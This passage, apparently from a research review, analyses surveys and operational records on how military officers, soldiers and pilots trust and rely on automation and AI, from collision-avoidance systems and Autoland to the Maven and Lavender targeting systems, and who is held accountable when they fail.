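- another country that had adopted the technology

A computer chose the values at random. An officer might have rated a fully autonomous strike system that killed two civilians, then a partly human-controlled system that relayed messages from space. After each description, officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

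Because the values were random, the fully autonomous systems were on average just as precise and as deadly as the others. The difference in average rating between fully autonomous and partly human-controlled systems therefore shows the effect of autonomy alone. Many features change at once, which also makes it harder for officers to give whichever answer looks best. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which one step of the original scale equals 0.25.

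| Feature | Compared with | Change in average trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Full autonomy** | Partial human control | −0.09 |
| **Highest precision** | Moderate precision, the lowest on offer | +0.11 |
| **Most civilian deaths (1,000 to 2,000)** | 0 to 2 deaths | −0.31 |
| **High contribution to the mission** | Medium contribution | +0.05 |
| **International oversight** | No oversight | About +0.10 |

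Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12 when the system carried out strikes. Trust did not clearly differ by platform or by which other country had adopted the technology, even when that country was China or Russia.

Most of these effects are less than half a step on the five-point scale. Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, but their average trust rating was about 0.65, or 3.6 out of 5. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, slightly above neutral, and the systems that killed the most civilians averaged 0.47, just below it.

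Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, but it may not have been an effect on trust. Trust is an expectation about how a system will perform, and these officers already knew how the system had performed. An officer who gave a low rating to a system that had killed 1,000 civilians may have been condemning the result. Some officers' comments support this reading. One wrote that a system's civilian casualties were acceptable if it saved at least as many US soldiers, which is a judgement about when to use a weapon rather than whether it will work.

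Another officer wanted strike systems "without a human to hold accountable" to be more than 95 percent accurate. This officer seems to have wanted greater accuracy to make up for the lack of accountability. But as the earlier detector example showed, 95 percent accuracy can still leave most alarms false when few contacts are hostile.

### Whether oversight attracts officers because it protects them

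Officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI also tended to trust the technology more. Lushenko suggests that such approval could shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong, and that officers may prefer broad oversight partly because it spreads accountability for mistakes such as civilian deaths.

This is conjecture, because the survey did not vary or measure the blame a commander would face. Officers could also value oversight because they expect a regulated system to be better tested, or because they want to obey the law. One officer gave the second reason, writing that international oversight would ensure compliance with international law. The congressional result is weaker still, because it comes from comparing officers who held different opinions, not from randomly assigned features, and it was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

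Systems under international regulation averaged 0.67 and those under US regulation 0.66, so the survey did not show that officers preferred international to national oversight. The benefit came from having some oversight. To test whether officers value oversight because it protects them from blame, researchers could add a feature that states whether an inquiry would hold the commander personally accountable. If officers want protection, oversight should raise their trust more when they would face the inquiry themselves.

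### Battlefield scenarios and strategic decisions

The paper claims to explain trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis or how to end a war. But its scenarios describe battlefield technology, specifying the platform, how precise it is and how many soldiers it saves. An officer could trust an AI system to guide a strike and still refuse its advice on whether to start a war. In the Modern War Institute article, Lushenko presented this survey as a study of trust in AI on the battlefield.

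Lushenko replies that the results probably apply at every level of war, because these officers' job is to connect battlefield operations with strategic aims. But the same paper cites evidence that military personnel distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, which makes it harder to justify applying the results to every level. Lushenko acknowledges that researchers who disagree could repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone does, it is safer to treat the results as evidence about weapons and other battlefield systems.

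The officers also gave these answers three years ago, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, when few could have had much experience of AI that writes plans or analyses intelligence. Their general concern about civilian deaths is probably less out of date than their estimate of what AI can do.

### Cadets, soldiers and British officers

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 US cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the AI systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. A larger benefit justifies acting on less certain advice, but these answers do not show whether the cadets were willing to accept too little accuracy. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment followed wrong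 AI advice less often than civilians, so a trusting attitude may not lead to careless behaviour.

Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, examined the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI in future wars. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed "minotaur" warfare, in which an AI makes the decisions and people carry them out. Lushenko said cadets could be trained to trust and support this arrangement. Showing that training has this effect would require measuring the same cadets' trust before and after it.

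Lushenko cites *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that British officers judge military AI by much the same factors, but that study was about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to push a person's body or mind beyond its normal abilities. Miron and colleagues held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel on ethical principles such as informed consent, privacy and accountability. Someone's views on performance-enhancing implants are weak evidence of whether they would follow a targeting algorithm.

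The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on interviews with British defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI about its use in battlefield command. It identifies legal accountability as one of the main difficulties, along with the limits of the technology and the role of private companies. Because the interviewees were not all commanders, the findings are evidence of the British defence community's concerns rather than of how much commanders themselves trust AI.

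Soldiers closer to the fighting disagree widely about letting AI use lethal force. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collected the views of more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, many of them just after field exercises. Some said they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, while others would let AI identify, target and attack without a person's approval. The soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and detection.

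In written answers, soldiers asked for at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 percent for friendly troops and civilians. In another questionnaire, however, soldiers said an AI would have to be 70 to 80 percent confident, on average, before they acted on its output. By the earlier threshold formula, a 75 percent threshold implies that a wrong action does three times as much harm as a missed opportunity, and a 90 percent threshold implies nine times as much. Part of the difference may arise because the second questionnaire covered several stages of an attack, including some before anyone fires. Only 22 soldiers answered that questionnaire.

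The soldiers also wanted emergency stops, the system's success and failure rates in similar missions, and test results from independent evaluators. These requests are sensible because the soldiers have to judge when a weapon will work.

### Air Force pilots as parents of a machine

*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* describes interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine that was still developing, so they would feel responsible for its behaviour and might not lose trust in it if it acted unethically. Once they thought the machine had matured, an unethical action would probably lower their trust.

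Forgiving the immature machine can be consistent with calibrated trust. A pilot who already expects frequent mistakes learns little from one more, whereas a serious mistake by a system that seemed reliable is a reason to reconsider how much to trust it. But the pilot would also have to supervise the immature machine closely, because forgiving its mistakes doesn't make them less harmful.

Sparrow used the same comparison to parents to excuse a weapon's programmers from blame. The interviewed pilots compared themselves to the parents, although they would not have designed the machine and might have had little say in its training. Their sense of responsibility could encourage them to supervise the machine carefully, but it could also lead them to accept blame for faults they could not correct.

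The parent comparison also doesn't establish when a machine counts as mature. A child matures gradually while its parents watch, but a software update can change a machine's behaviour overnight. A pilot who considers the machine mature may stop supervising it just when a new version needs watching. The law on the pilot in command does not distinguish between mature and immature machines.

If a mature machine acted wrongly, the pilots would want to understand how it had reached its decision before they trusted it again, though they doubted they would be able to. They would also expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve. A human colleague's promise to improve is some evidence of effort, but a message on a screen is evidence only if engineers have changed the system and tested it.

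Interviews with 14 people can reveal what views pilots hold, but they are a poor way to estimate how common those views are. If one pilot in five held a certain view, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one of 14 randomly chosen pilots held it. But the same 14 could not show whether the true share was one in five or two in five. The pilots were also describing imagined teammates, so they may feel differently after a real one has made a mistake on their flight.

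### Airline pilots and AI in the cockpit

Miller, Holley and colleagues surveyed 220 pilots online between November 2024 and August 2025 for *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (2025). Three-quarters were airline captains or first officers, and another 12 percent were flight instructors.

| Question | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust AI to assist with pilot tasks** | 52% | 29% | 19% |
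| **Confident that AI can make accurate and timely decisions** | 35% | 39% | 27% |
| **Confident that AI is safe and reliable** | 33% | 39% | 29% |
| **Would trust AI to prevent a mistake without their intervention** | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| **Would trust an AI's decision as much as a human's** | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| **Important to be able to override AI and stay informed** | 93% | 6% | 1% |

Miller and colleagues interpret these answers more favourably. They report that over 70 percent of pilots think AI makes accurate, timely decisions and is safe, and they are troubled that only 52 percent trust it. The gap arises because they counted neutral answers as positive for accuracy and safety, but not for trust. Without the neutral answers, more pilots trust AI to assist them than believe it is accurate or safe.

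That order makes sense if the pilots expect to remain in charge. A pilot can welcome help from a system that is sometimes wrong if they can check it and take over, but they need much stronger evidence before letting it act alone. Support was 52 percent for assistance but 25 percent for preventing a mistake without the pilot's intervention, so many pilots seem to distinguish between functions, which fits Lee and See's idea of specificity.

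It is less clear what the pilots meant by AI. The survey gave them a ground-proximity warning system as an example of simple AI, and 39 percent did not agree that they saw a clear distinction between AI and automation. One pilot may have been thinking of a decades-old terrain warning system and another of a chatbot. Without knowing which system each pilot had in mind, researchers cannot tell whether the 52 percent figure reflects too much trust or too little.

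Experience in crewed aircraft may change the standard by which operators judge drones. *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation* (Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 drone operators. Those with at least 100 hours in crewed aircraft rated drones as less trustworthy than the others did, although the two groups were equally inclined to trust automation in general. The experienced pilots may have noticed real weaknesses, or they may have been comparing drones with an aircraft they preferred to fly. We would need the drones' actual failure rates to tell which group judged them more accurately.

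### Flying with fewer pilots

Airline pilots are much more hostile to automation that would replace a colleague. Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026), in *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, surveyed 125 active, former and prospective commercial pilots about two proposals. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot leaves the cockpit to rest during the cruise while the other stays on duty. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board.

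About 81 percent of the pilots rejected reduced crews. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.1 for the first proposal and 1.6 for the second. In their comments, pilots stressed emergencies, workload, fatigue and the loss of a second person to catch mistakes. Pilots who trusted automation more were more accepting, but the correlation was moderate (0.32) and leaves most of the variation between pilots unexplained.

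Acceptance had no significant correlation with worry about losing one's job (−0.07). Kranich and colleagues conclude that pilots' views depend mainly on safety and not on their careers. The evidence for this is limited because the questions about job insecurity did not measure it very consistently, and with 125 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.10. More importantly, an interest that nearly all pilots share would not produce a correlation. Pilots who feel secure in their own jobs may still want to protect the profession's size, pay and standing.

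### Who should answer when an AI controller fails

EASA asked a wider group of aviation professionals about accountability in a survey that closed in January 2024. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, analysed answers from 231 people who worked with AI or were affected by it, including engineers, regulators and operational staff. Respondents rated eight hypothetical uses of AI for comfort, trust and acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7. The overall average was 4.4, just above neutral.

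Respondents gave the lowest score to a scenario in which AI took over an air traffic controller's role and the controller gradually lost the skill to step in. They gave the highest to AI that assigned airlines to airport terminals. AI that could take over and abort a landing by itself received an average acceptance rating of 4.3. Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74 percent) rejected at least one of the eight uses. That share could be high even if few people rejected each use. If each person had only a 16 percent chance of rejecting any given use, independently of the rest, about 75 percent would reject at least one.

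In another scenario, an AI controller directs aircraft through a sector and resolves conflicts between them, while a human planner coordinates the traffic entering and leaving. The AI fails and two aircraft come too close together, but there are no further consequences. Respondents chose who should be responsible and who should be accountable.

| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Air navigation service provider** | 34% | 39% |
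| **Authority that approved or oversaw the system** | 16% | 27% |
| **Manufacturer of the AI controller** | 15% | 15% |
| **Designer of the AI controller** | 23% | 13% |
| **Human planner** | 13% | 6% |

Most respondents wanted accountability to lie with organisations that could choose, test or approve the system. Respondents had a good reason not to hold the planner accountable, since the planner was not directing the aircraft when the AI failed. The survey also asked them to imagine that they were the planner, which may have made them more lenient. The results therefore cannot show how they would judge a captain who engaged an AI system and had the authority to override it.

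Nearly all of them (98 percent) wanted rules on accountability for highly automated systems. One respondent wrote, "I would fear that any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine". A rule could reduce that fear by stating in advance what the person must monitor and who answers for the rest. It would also give investigators a standard set before the accident.

### The pilots' associations

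In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (2025), the European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, set out a joint position. They accept that pilots will remain accountable for decisions made with AI, and argue that pilots must therefore have enough understanding and authority to control those decisions. They say an AI system should offer options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot should choose among the options and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output.

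The associations also warn that if pilots shared decisions with an AI system, uncertainty about liability could lead people to try to shift blame instead of choosing the best outcome. The experiment with radiologists suggested the same kind of defensive reliance. The associations object to campaigns to build trust in AI as a brand, and say that trust should come from certification, training and an accurate understanding of a system's limits.

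The icing experiments support the demand to show pilots an aid's confidence level, while the drone-security experiment seems to weaken the case for explanations. The associations' principle that AI should only offer options could lead to deaths if a pilot is unconscious or has no time to choose. It is most convincing when the pilot has the time and information to compare the options.

Pilots have an occupational interest in these arguments, because a rule that a pilot must always make the final choice protects their jobs and status as well as passengers. The European Cockpit Association's concept paper *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* describes the airline pilot as irreplaceable and as the "safety conscience" of air transport. In *Two Pilots, One Priority*, IFALPA opposes taking pilots off the flight deck in favour of automation. The joint position on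 AI also calls for collective compensation when companies use pilots' data to build commercial systems.

This interest is a reason to check the associations' claims, but not to dismiss them. Pilots are on board when the automation fails, so they have a stronger personal interest in safety than most people in the industry. Manufacturers and airlines also have a financial interest, because smaller crews cost less. The EASA scores cannot separate concern about jobs from concern about safety, since the use that respondents liked least threatened both controllers' jobs and their ability to prevent a collision. Researchers could distinguish the two more clearly by asking pilots about systems that pose the same risk to a flight but differ in whether they would reduce the number of pilots.

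Career interests may give airline pilots a reason to sound more doubtful about AI than they are, and ambitious military officers a reason to sound more enthusiastic. Lushenko said in the podcast that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because military leaders present AI as essential for keeping an advantage over an enemy.

### Why stated trust may not predict reliance

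Officers and pilots may have to rely on a system regularly even if they never come to trust it. Lushenko notes that senior officers may have to adopt AI if political and military leaders order it, although they can influence how their forces develop it and train with it. Pilots may likewise have to use a system because their airline's procedures require it.

People also differ in how certain they need to be before they act. Suppose one officer thinks a system's label is 85 percent likely to be right but requires 90 percent before firing, while another thinks it is 70 percent likely to be right and requires 60. Only the second officer fires, despite trusting the system less. None of these surveys measured both how reliable a person thinks a system is and how certain that same person needs to be, so readers cannot use them to predict which officer would fire.

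The conditions in which people are surveyed also affect their answers. Lushenko's survey could not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a real crisis. Mezzacappa and colleagues recommend asking soldiers about a specific weapon after they have used it, or at least seen it demonstrated, so that their answers depend less on speculation.

The British defence laboratory Dstl (2026) described a trial in which participants reviewed the decisions of a simulated lead medic and decided whether they trusted the medic enough to delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Withholding this information prevents general opinions about AI from affecting the choice, but it also means that participants don't know, as a commander normally would, that no human colleague will share the accountability if the decision is wrong.

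## How operators treat automation already in service

Records of real operations show what pilots and commanders did when a mistake could kill someone. They are messier than experiments because nobody controlled when the system erred and the records often leave out what the operator knew at the time.

### Why a TCAS order overrides the controller

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It first warns the crew about traffic and, if the danger grows, issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate their orders so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

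Under UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must immediately follow an order from the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), even if a controller has told them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the order. Once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow the order, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from other affected aircraft. The pilot in command remains responsible for avoiding a collision under UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*. According to FlightGlobal, one reason to rank TCAS, a type of ACAS, above the controller is that the controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

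The rules were less clear on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft converged at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. In the cockpit transcript published by BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, one of the Tupolev's crew says, "It says 'climb'", and another answers, "He is guiding us down." The Tupolev's pilots followed the controller and the Boeing's followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's crew received the TCAS order, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

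BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) listed the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against TCAS as immediate causes. It also found that the international rules, national rules and operating manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had to choose between the controller and TCAS without clear guidance on which to follow. The controller had also told them the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* argues that this may have led the crew to suspect a third aircraft that TCAS was not showing.

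The coordinated design works only if both crews cooperate. The Boeing's pilots followed their TCAS instructions and died because the other crew did not follow theirs. A pilot who judges each instruction on its merits can therefore defeat the system, even if their judgement is usually good. This is a reason for a rule requiring pilots to rely on the system whatever they think of it.

According to Aviation Safety Network, a man who had lost his family in the collision blamed the controller and killed him in February 2004. BFU published its report about three months later. One of the systemic causes it identified was that the air navigation company had long tolerated leaving one controller on duty at night while the other rested.

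### How often pilots follow TCAS

The best evidence on pilot compliance comes from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of radar data to examine 1,176 collision-avoidance orders that lasted at least eight seconds. The share of orders that pilots followed correctly depended on how and when the researchers measured it.

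| Standard for a correct response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft has reached the required vertical speed** | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| **Aircraft has changed speed as much as it could in the time** | 55.0% | 53.7% |

The first standard is too strict at eight seconds. Pilots get five seconds to react and should then accelerate at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. A pilot who is descending at 1,000 feet a minute when told to climb at 1,500 would need about ten seconds to reach that rate, even with a perfect response.

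By the second standard, another 31.4 percent of pilots had moved in the right direction after eight seconds, but too weakly. The remaining 14 percent or so did nothing, went the wrong way or overreacted. Pilots did worst with orders to climb or descend, responding correctly no more than 33 percent of the time by either standard. The reasons can't be determined from radar. A weak response might come from doubt about the order, but also from lack of practice or a wish to avoid throwing passengers around.

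*TCAS RA Survey* summarises a voluntary EUROCONTROL survey in which 3,800 pilots from 90 countries gave reasons for not following orders from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. They had failed to follow an estimated 11 percent of orders over the five years to 2017. In 45 percent of these cases, the pilot had seen the other aircraft and decided to avoid it by eye. ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the order, so this isn't a valid reason. But even a perfect pilot would not follow every order, for example when the aircraft is near the ground or the order ends before the pilot can respond. Legitimate reasons like these may explain about 38 percent of the cases.

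The rule makes obeying TCAS easier to defend, yet many pilots still preferred to rely on their own eyes, much as the Australian cadets did with labelled video. Experience may reinforce this habit. IATA's *Safety Report Executive Summary and Safety Overview 2025* counts only three mid-air collisions between 2016 and 2025, so a pilot who ignores an order will nearly always survive and may conclude that ignoring it was safe. In the radar data, however, correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft.

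Two remedies don't rely on each pilot's experience. Airlines in IATA's data-sharing programme can now compare their crews' responses using EUROCONTROL's second standard. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the order or the cockpit display guide the pilot through it. If the autopilot flies it, slow pilot reactions matter less, but the pilot must notice if the autopilot responds wrongly.

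### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control without pilot input, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. This can save a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn or has not noticed the ground approaching.

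The engineers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) ranked preventing a collision third among their aims, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. An unwanted pull-up during a low-level attack could itself be dangerous, and pilots who kept experiencing them would want to switch the system off. To avoid interfering, Auto-GCAS acts only at the last moment, which leaves a small margin for error if the map or the predicted path is wrong.

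AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes how an F-16 pilot blacked out during a practice fight with his instructor in May 2016, and Auto-GCAS righted the aircraft with a few thousand feet to spare. He remembered waking up and hearing the word "recover". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, the US Air Force began installing the system across its F-16 fleet in 2013 and soon credited it with saving four pilots. The total later passed ten.

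Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory said in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots at first did not like a system that took full control of their aircraft. The laboratory and its partners tracked pilots' attitudes as the system entered service. According to slides presented to the National Academies, they interviewed and surveyed about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018. As part of this work, *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) studied operational fighter pilots, and *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported the first year of field interviews.

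A separate study, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that test pilots' trust depended on the absence of nuisance activations, evasive manoeuvres like those a pilot would make, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. In Lee and See's terms, these pilots based their trust on both performance and process.

Pilots would notice unwanted pull-ups in ordinary flying, so a long period without any is good evidence that the system rarely interferes. They learn much less from experience about whether it will save them. Four rescues would be a 100% success rate if four pilots had needed rescuing, but only 50% if eight had, and a pilot whom the system failed to save may not be alive to report it. Estimating the success rate therefore requires crash investigations and tests as well as survivors' accounts.

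### The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Emergency Autoland can land a small aircraft after its pilot becomes unable to fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically. It picks an airport, flies there while broadcasting over the radio, lands, and shuts down the engines.

AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) confirmed that Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The aircraft's emergency systems engaged automatically and landed it near Denver. Autoland announced that the pilots were incapacitated, although neither was.

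Buffalo River Aviation, which managed the aircraft, called leaving Autoland on "conservative judgment", according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. In a statement quoted by The Air Current, the company said the crew faced a complex situation and wanted to use every available tool and avoid adding variables. It said the pilots were ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned, and cited the pilot in command's authority to break rules in an emergency. The pilots themselves had not yet spoken publicly. They may have had another good reason for caution, because people short of oxygen often don't notice that their judgement is failing.

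Garmin and the regulators had planned for aircraft whose pilots were unconscious. Such an aircraft will probably crash without Autoland, so they accepted lower reliability than they would require of an airliner's automatic landing system. Suppose Autoland lands safely 99 times in 100. It would save nearly everyone whose pilot had collapsed. But if alert pilots in the same emergency would land safely 999 times in 1,000, leaving Autoland on would make a crash ten times as likely. By Okamura and Yamada's standard, those pilots should take over. The King Air crew knew neither figure, and the loss of pressure may have made them less likely than usual to land safely themselves.

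The crew also had limited ways to supervise the system. The Air Current reports that the flight manual restricts Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation and does not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again. A nearby pilot recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The crew would apparently have had to cancel Autoland to change frequency.

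The Air Current argues that people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots if the landing had failed, whether or not the pilots had the information they needed. That is close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Pilots who used the Cirrus aircraft's whole-plane parachute when they might have landed by hand have faced similar criticism, though the manufacturer credits the parachute with saving 270 lives. The successful landing near Denver doesn't prove that the crew's choice was right. One success is consistent with any true success rate above about 5 percent, so Garmin's flight tests are far better evidence of what Autoland can do.

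### The Maven Smart System and the war against Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, analyses images and other data to identify possible targets, then passes those targets through a series of steps for military leaders to consider. In March 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that the whole department had Maven and that the work had previously involved eight or nine systems, ABC 17 News reported.

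Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim that, with Maven, 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 in the Iraq war. They also say that Maven cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. That number may describe the reduction in staff instead, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100. Neither figure measures how often Maven's suggestions were wrong or how often the 20 people caught the errors.

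US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively against Iran in 2026. Kahn and colleagues say it got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, the command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI tools could cut such processes to seconds, but that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Both accounts could be true if the software sorts data in seconds and commanders take minutes to decide.

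CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports that US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. A single team reviewing them all that day would have had 86 seconds for each, but twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war. The pace of the strikes therefore does not show how carefully people reviewed the targets.

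Even a careful review can fail if it uses the same bad information as the machine. CIGI says later reporting attributed a strike on an Iranian girls' school to outdated intelligence, probably not to AI. Had AI recommended the strike, an officer who checked the recommendation against that intelligence would have missed the error.

Retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports an attack decision and AI that controls it. If an officer must approve every target but almost never changes one, the AI formally only supports the decision, but the officer's share of responsibility could be close to zero by Douer and Meyer's measure.

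The Pentagon may not be able to check how well this arrangement works. A summary by the Royal Australian Air Force cites experts who say the Pentagon lacks the staff, testing facilities and evaluation processes to verify such systems independently. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that we can learn little from tests of AI models about how people will use them under stress and within a military hierarchy. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

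### Disputed accounts of Israel's Lavender system

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers about it. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. The outlets also reported that the army had approved wide use of Lavender after a sample check found it about 90 percent accurate.

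The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, think the accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike.

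The difference affects who should answer for mistakes. If analysts approved names without looking, they showed automation bias, and the superiors who set the pace share the blame. If commanders knowingly accepted a 90 percent standard, an analyst could follow the policy and still approve about one wrong person in ten. Commanders would then have to justify treating a wrongful attack as no more than nine times as harmful as sparing a militant, especially when the attack would also kill bystanders. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the military's records of what analysts saw and how long they took.

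### What operators can check and when they learn the result

| System | What the operator can check | When the result becomes clear | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TCAS** | Traffic display and sometimes the view outside | Usually within a minute | People on both aircraft |
| **Auto-GCAS** | Almost nothing during a rescue | Within seconds | The pilot |
| **Autoland** | Instruments and flight path | At landing | People on board |
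| **AI targeting** | Images and intelligence, if there is time | Sometimes after months, or never | People at or near the target |

Pilots share the danger, but the TCAS data suggest that this is not enough to make them rely on automation to the right degree when serious errors are rare. Officers who approve targets are often far from the people they might kill by mistake, and may hear nothing more about a strike. Wrongly rejecting a target can also harm their own forces, and that harm may be more visible to them than a civilian's death.

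Military records may not show whether AI was involved in a strike. The US defence department said it could not determine whether AI had been used in reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. Nobody can calculate an error rate for a system without knowing which decisions it influenced.

Acceptance rates are as poor a guide to calibration in service as they are in experiments. If a system recommends 100 targets and five are wrong, an officer who rejects those five has the same 95% acceptance rate as one who approves them and rejects five correct targets instead. To tell the two officers apart, investigators would need to establish which recommendations were right, including the ones the officers rejected.

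### The US Air Force's plans for AI agents

The US Air Force now wants its personnel to work with AI agents, software that can carry out a series of tasks on its own. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with these agents. Permissions matter for accountability because they determine what an agent may do without a person's approval.

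The service is also developing collaborative combat aircraft, which will fly uncrewed alongside crewed fighters. Former air force secretary Frank Kendall said simulations and exercises will be key to building operators' trust in them, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026). Some companies want to go further. At an air force conference in September, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which sells counter-drone weapons, described people starting inside the decision loop and eventually moving outside it, according to *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026). Hiatt argued that trust is crucial when operators have only seconds to respond to a drone attack. He has a commercial interest in operators trusting such weapons, though the time pressure is real.

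Experience with Auto-GCAS supports Kendall's emphasis on demonstrations, but that system has one narrow job, and engineers can test whether it pulls the aircraft up in time. An AI agent's tasks may vary between missions, so success at one task is weaker evidence that it will succeed at another. Exercises can provide feedback that combat does not, because the organisers know which targets are real and can tell crews the same day. But organisers would have to make the uncrewed aircraft fail without warning in some missions to teach pilots when not to trust it.

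## What accident investigations show about reliance and blame

Accident investigators can reconstruct a single decision in far more detail than service records allow. They recover data recorders, interview survivors and work out what each display showed second by second. Some inquiries also recommend punishment, while others leave that to the courts. The four accidents described here involved conventional automation, which follows rules engineers wrote, rather than machine learning.

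### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield also used by Iran's military. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. Data from the ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles, showed a slow aircraft climbing in a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew misread the data and concluded that the aircraft was descending at the speed of a fighter. They took it for an Iranian F-14, and Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired.

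The crew could have read the altitude again or compared their assessment with those of other ships. According to an account published by the Iran Chamber Society, *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the airliner's transponder sent the same civilian code throughout, while people in the operations room reported a code associated with F-14s. Personnel on the nearby USS *Sides* judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the missiles were fired. A timetable would have helped less than usual because the flight was 27 minutes late.

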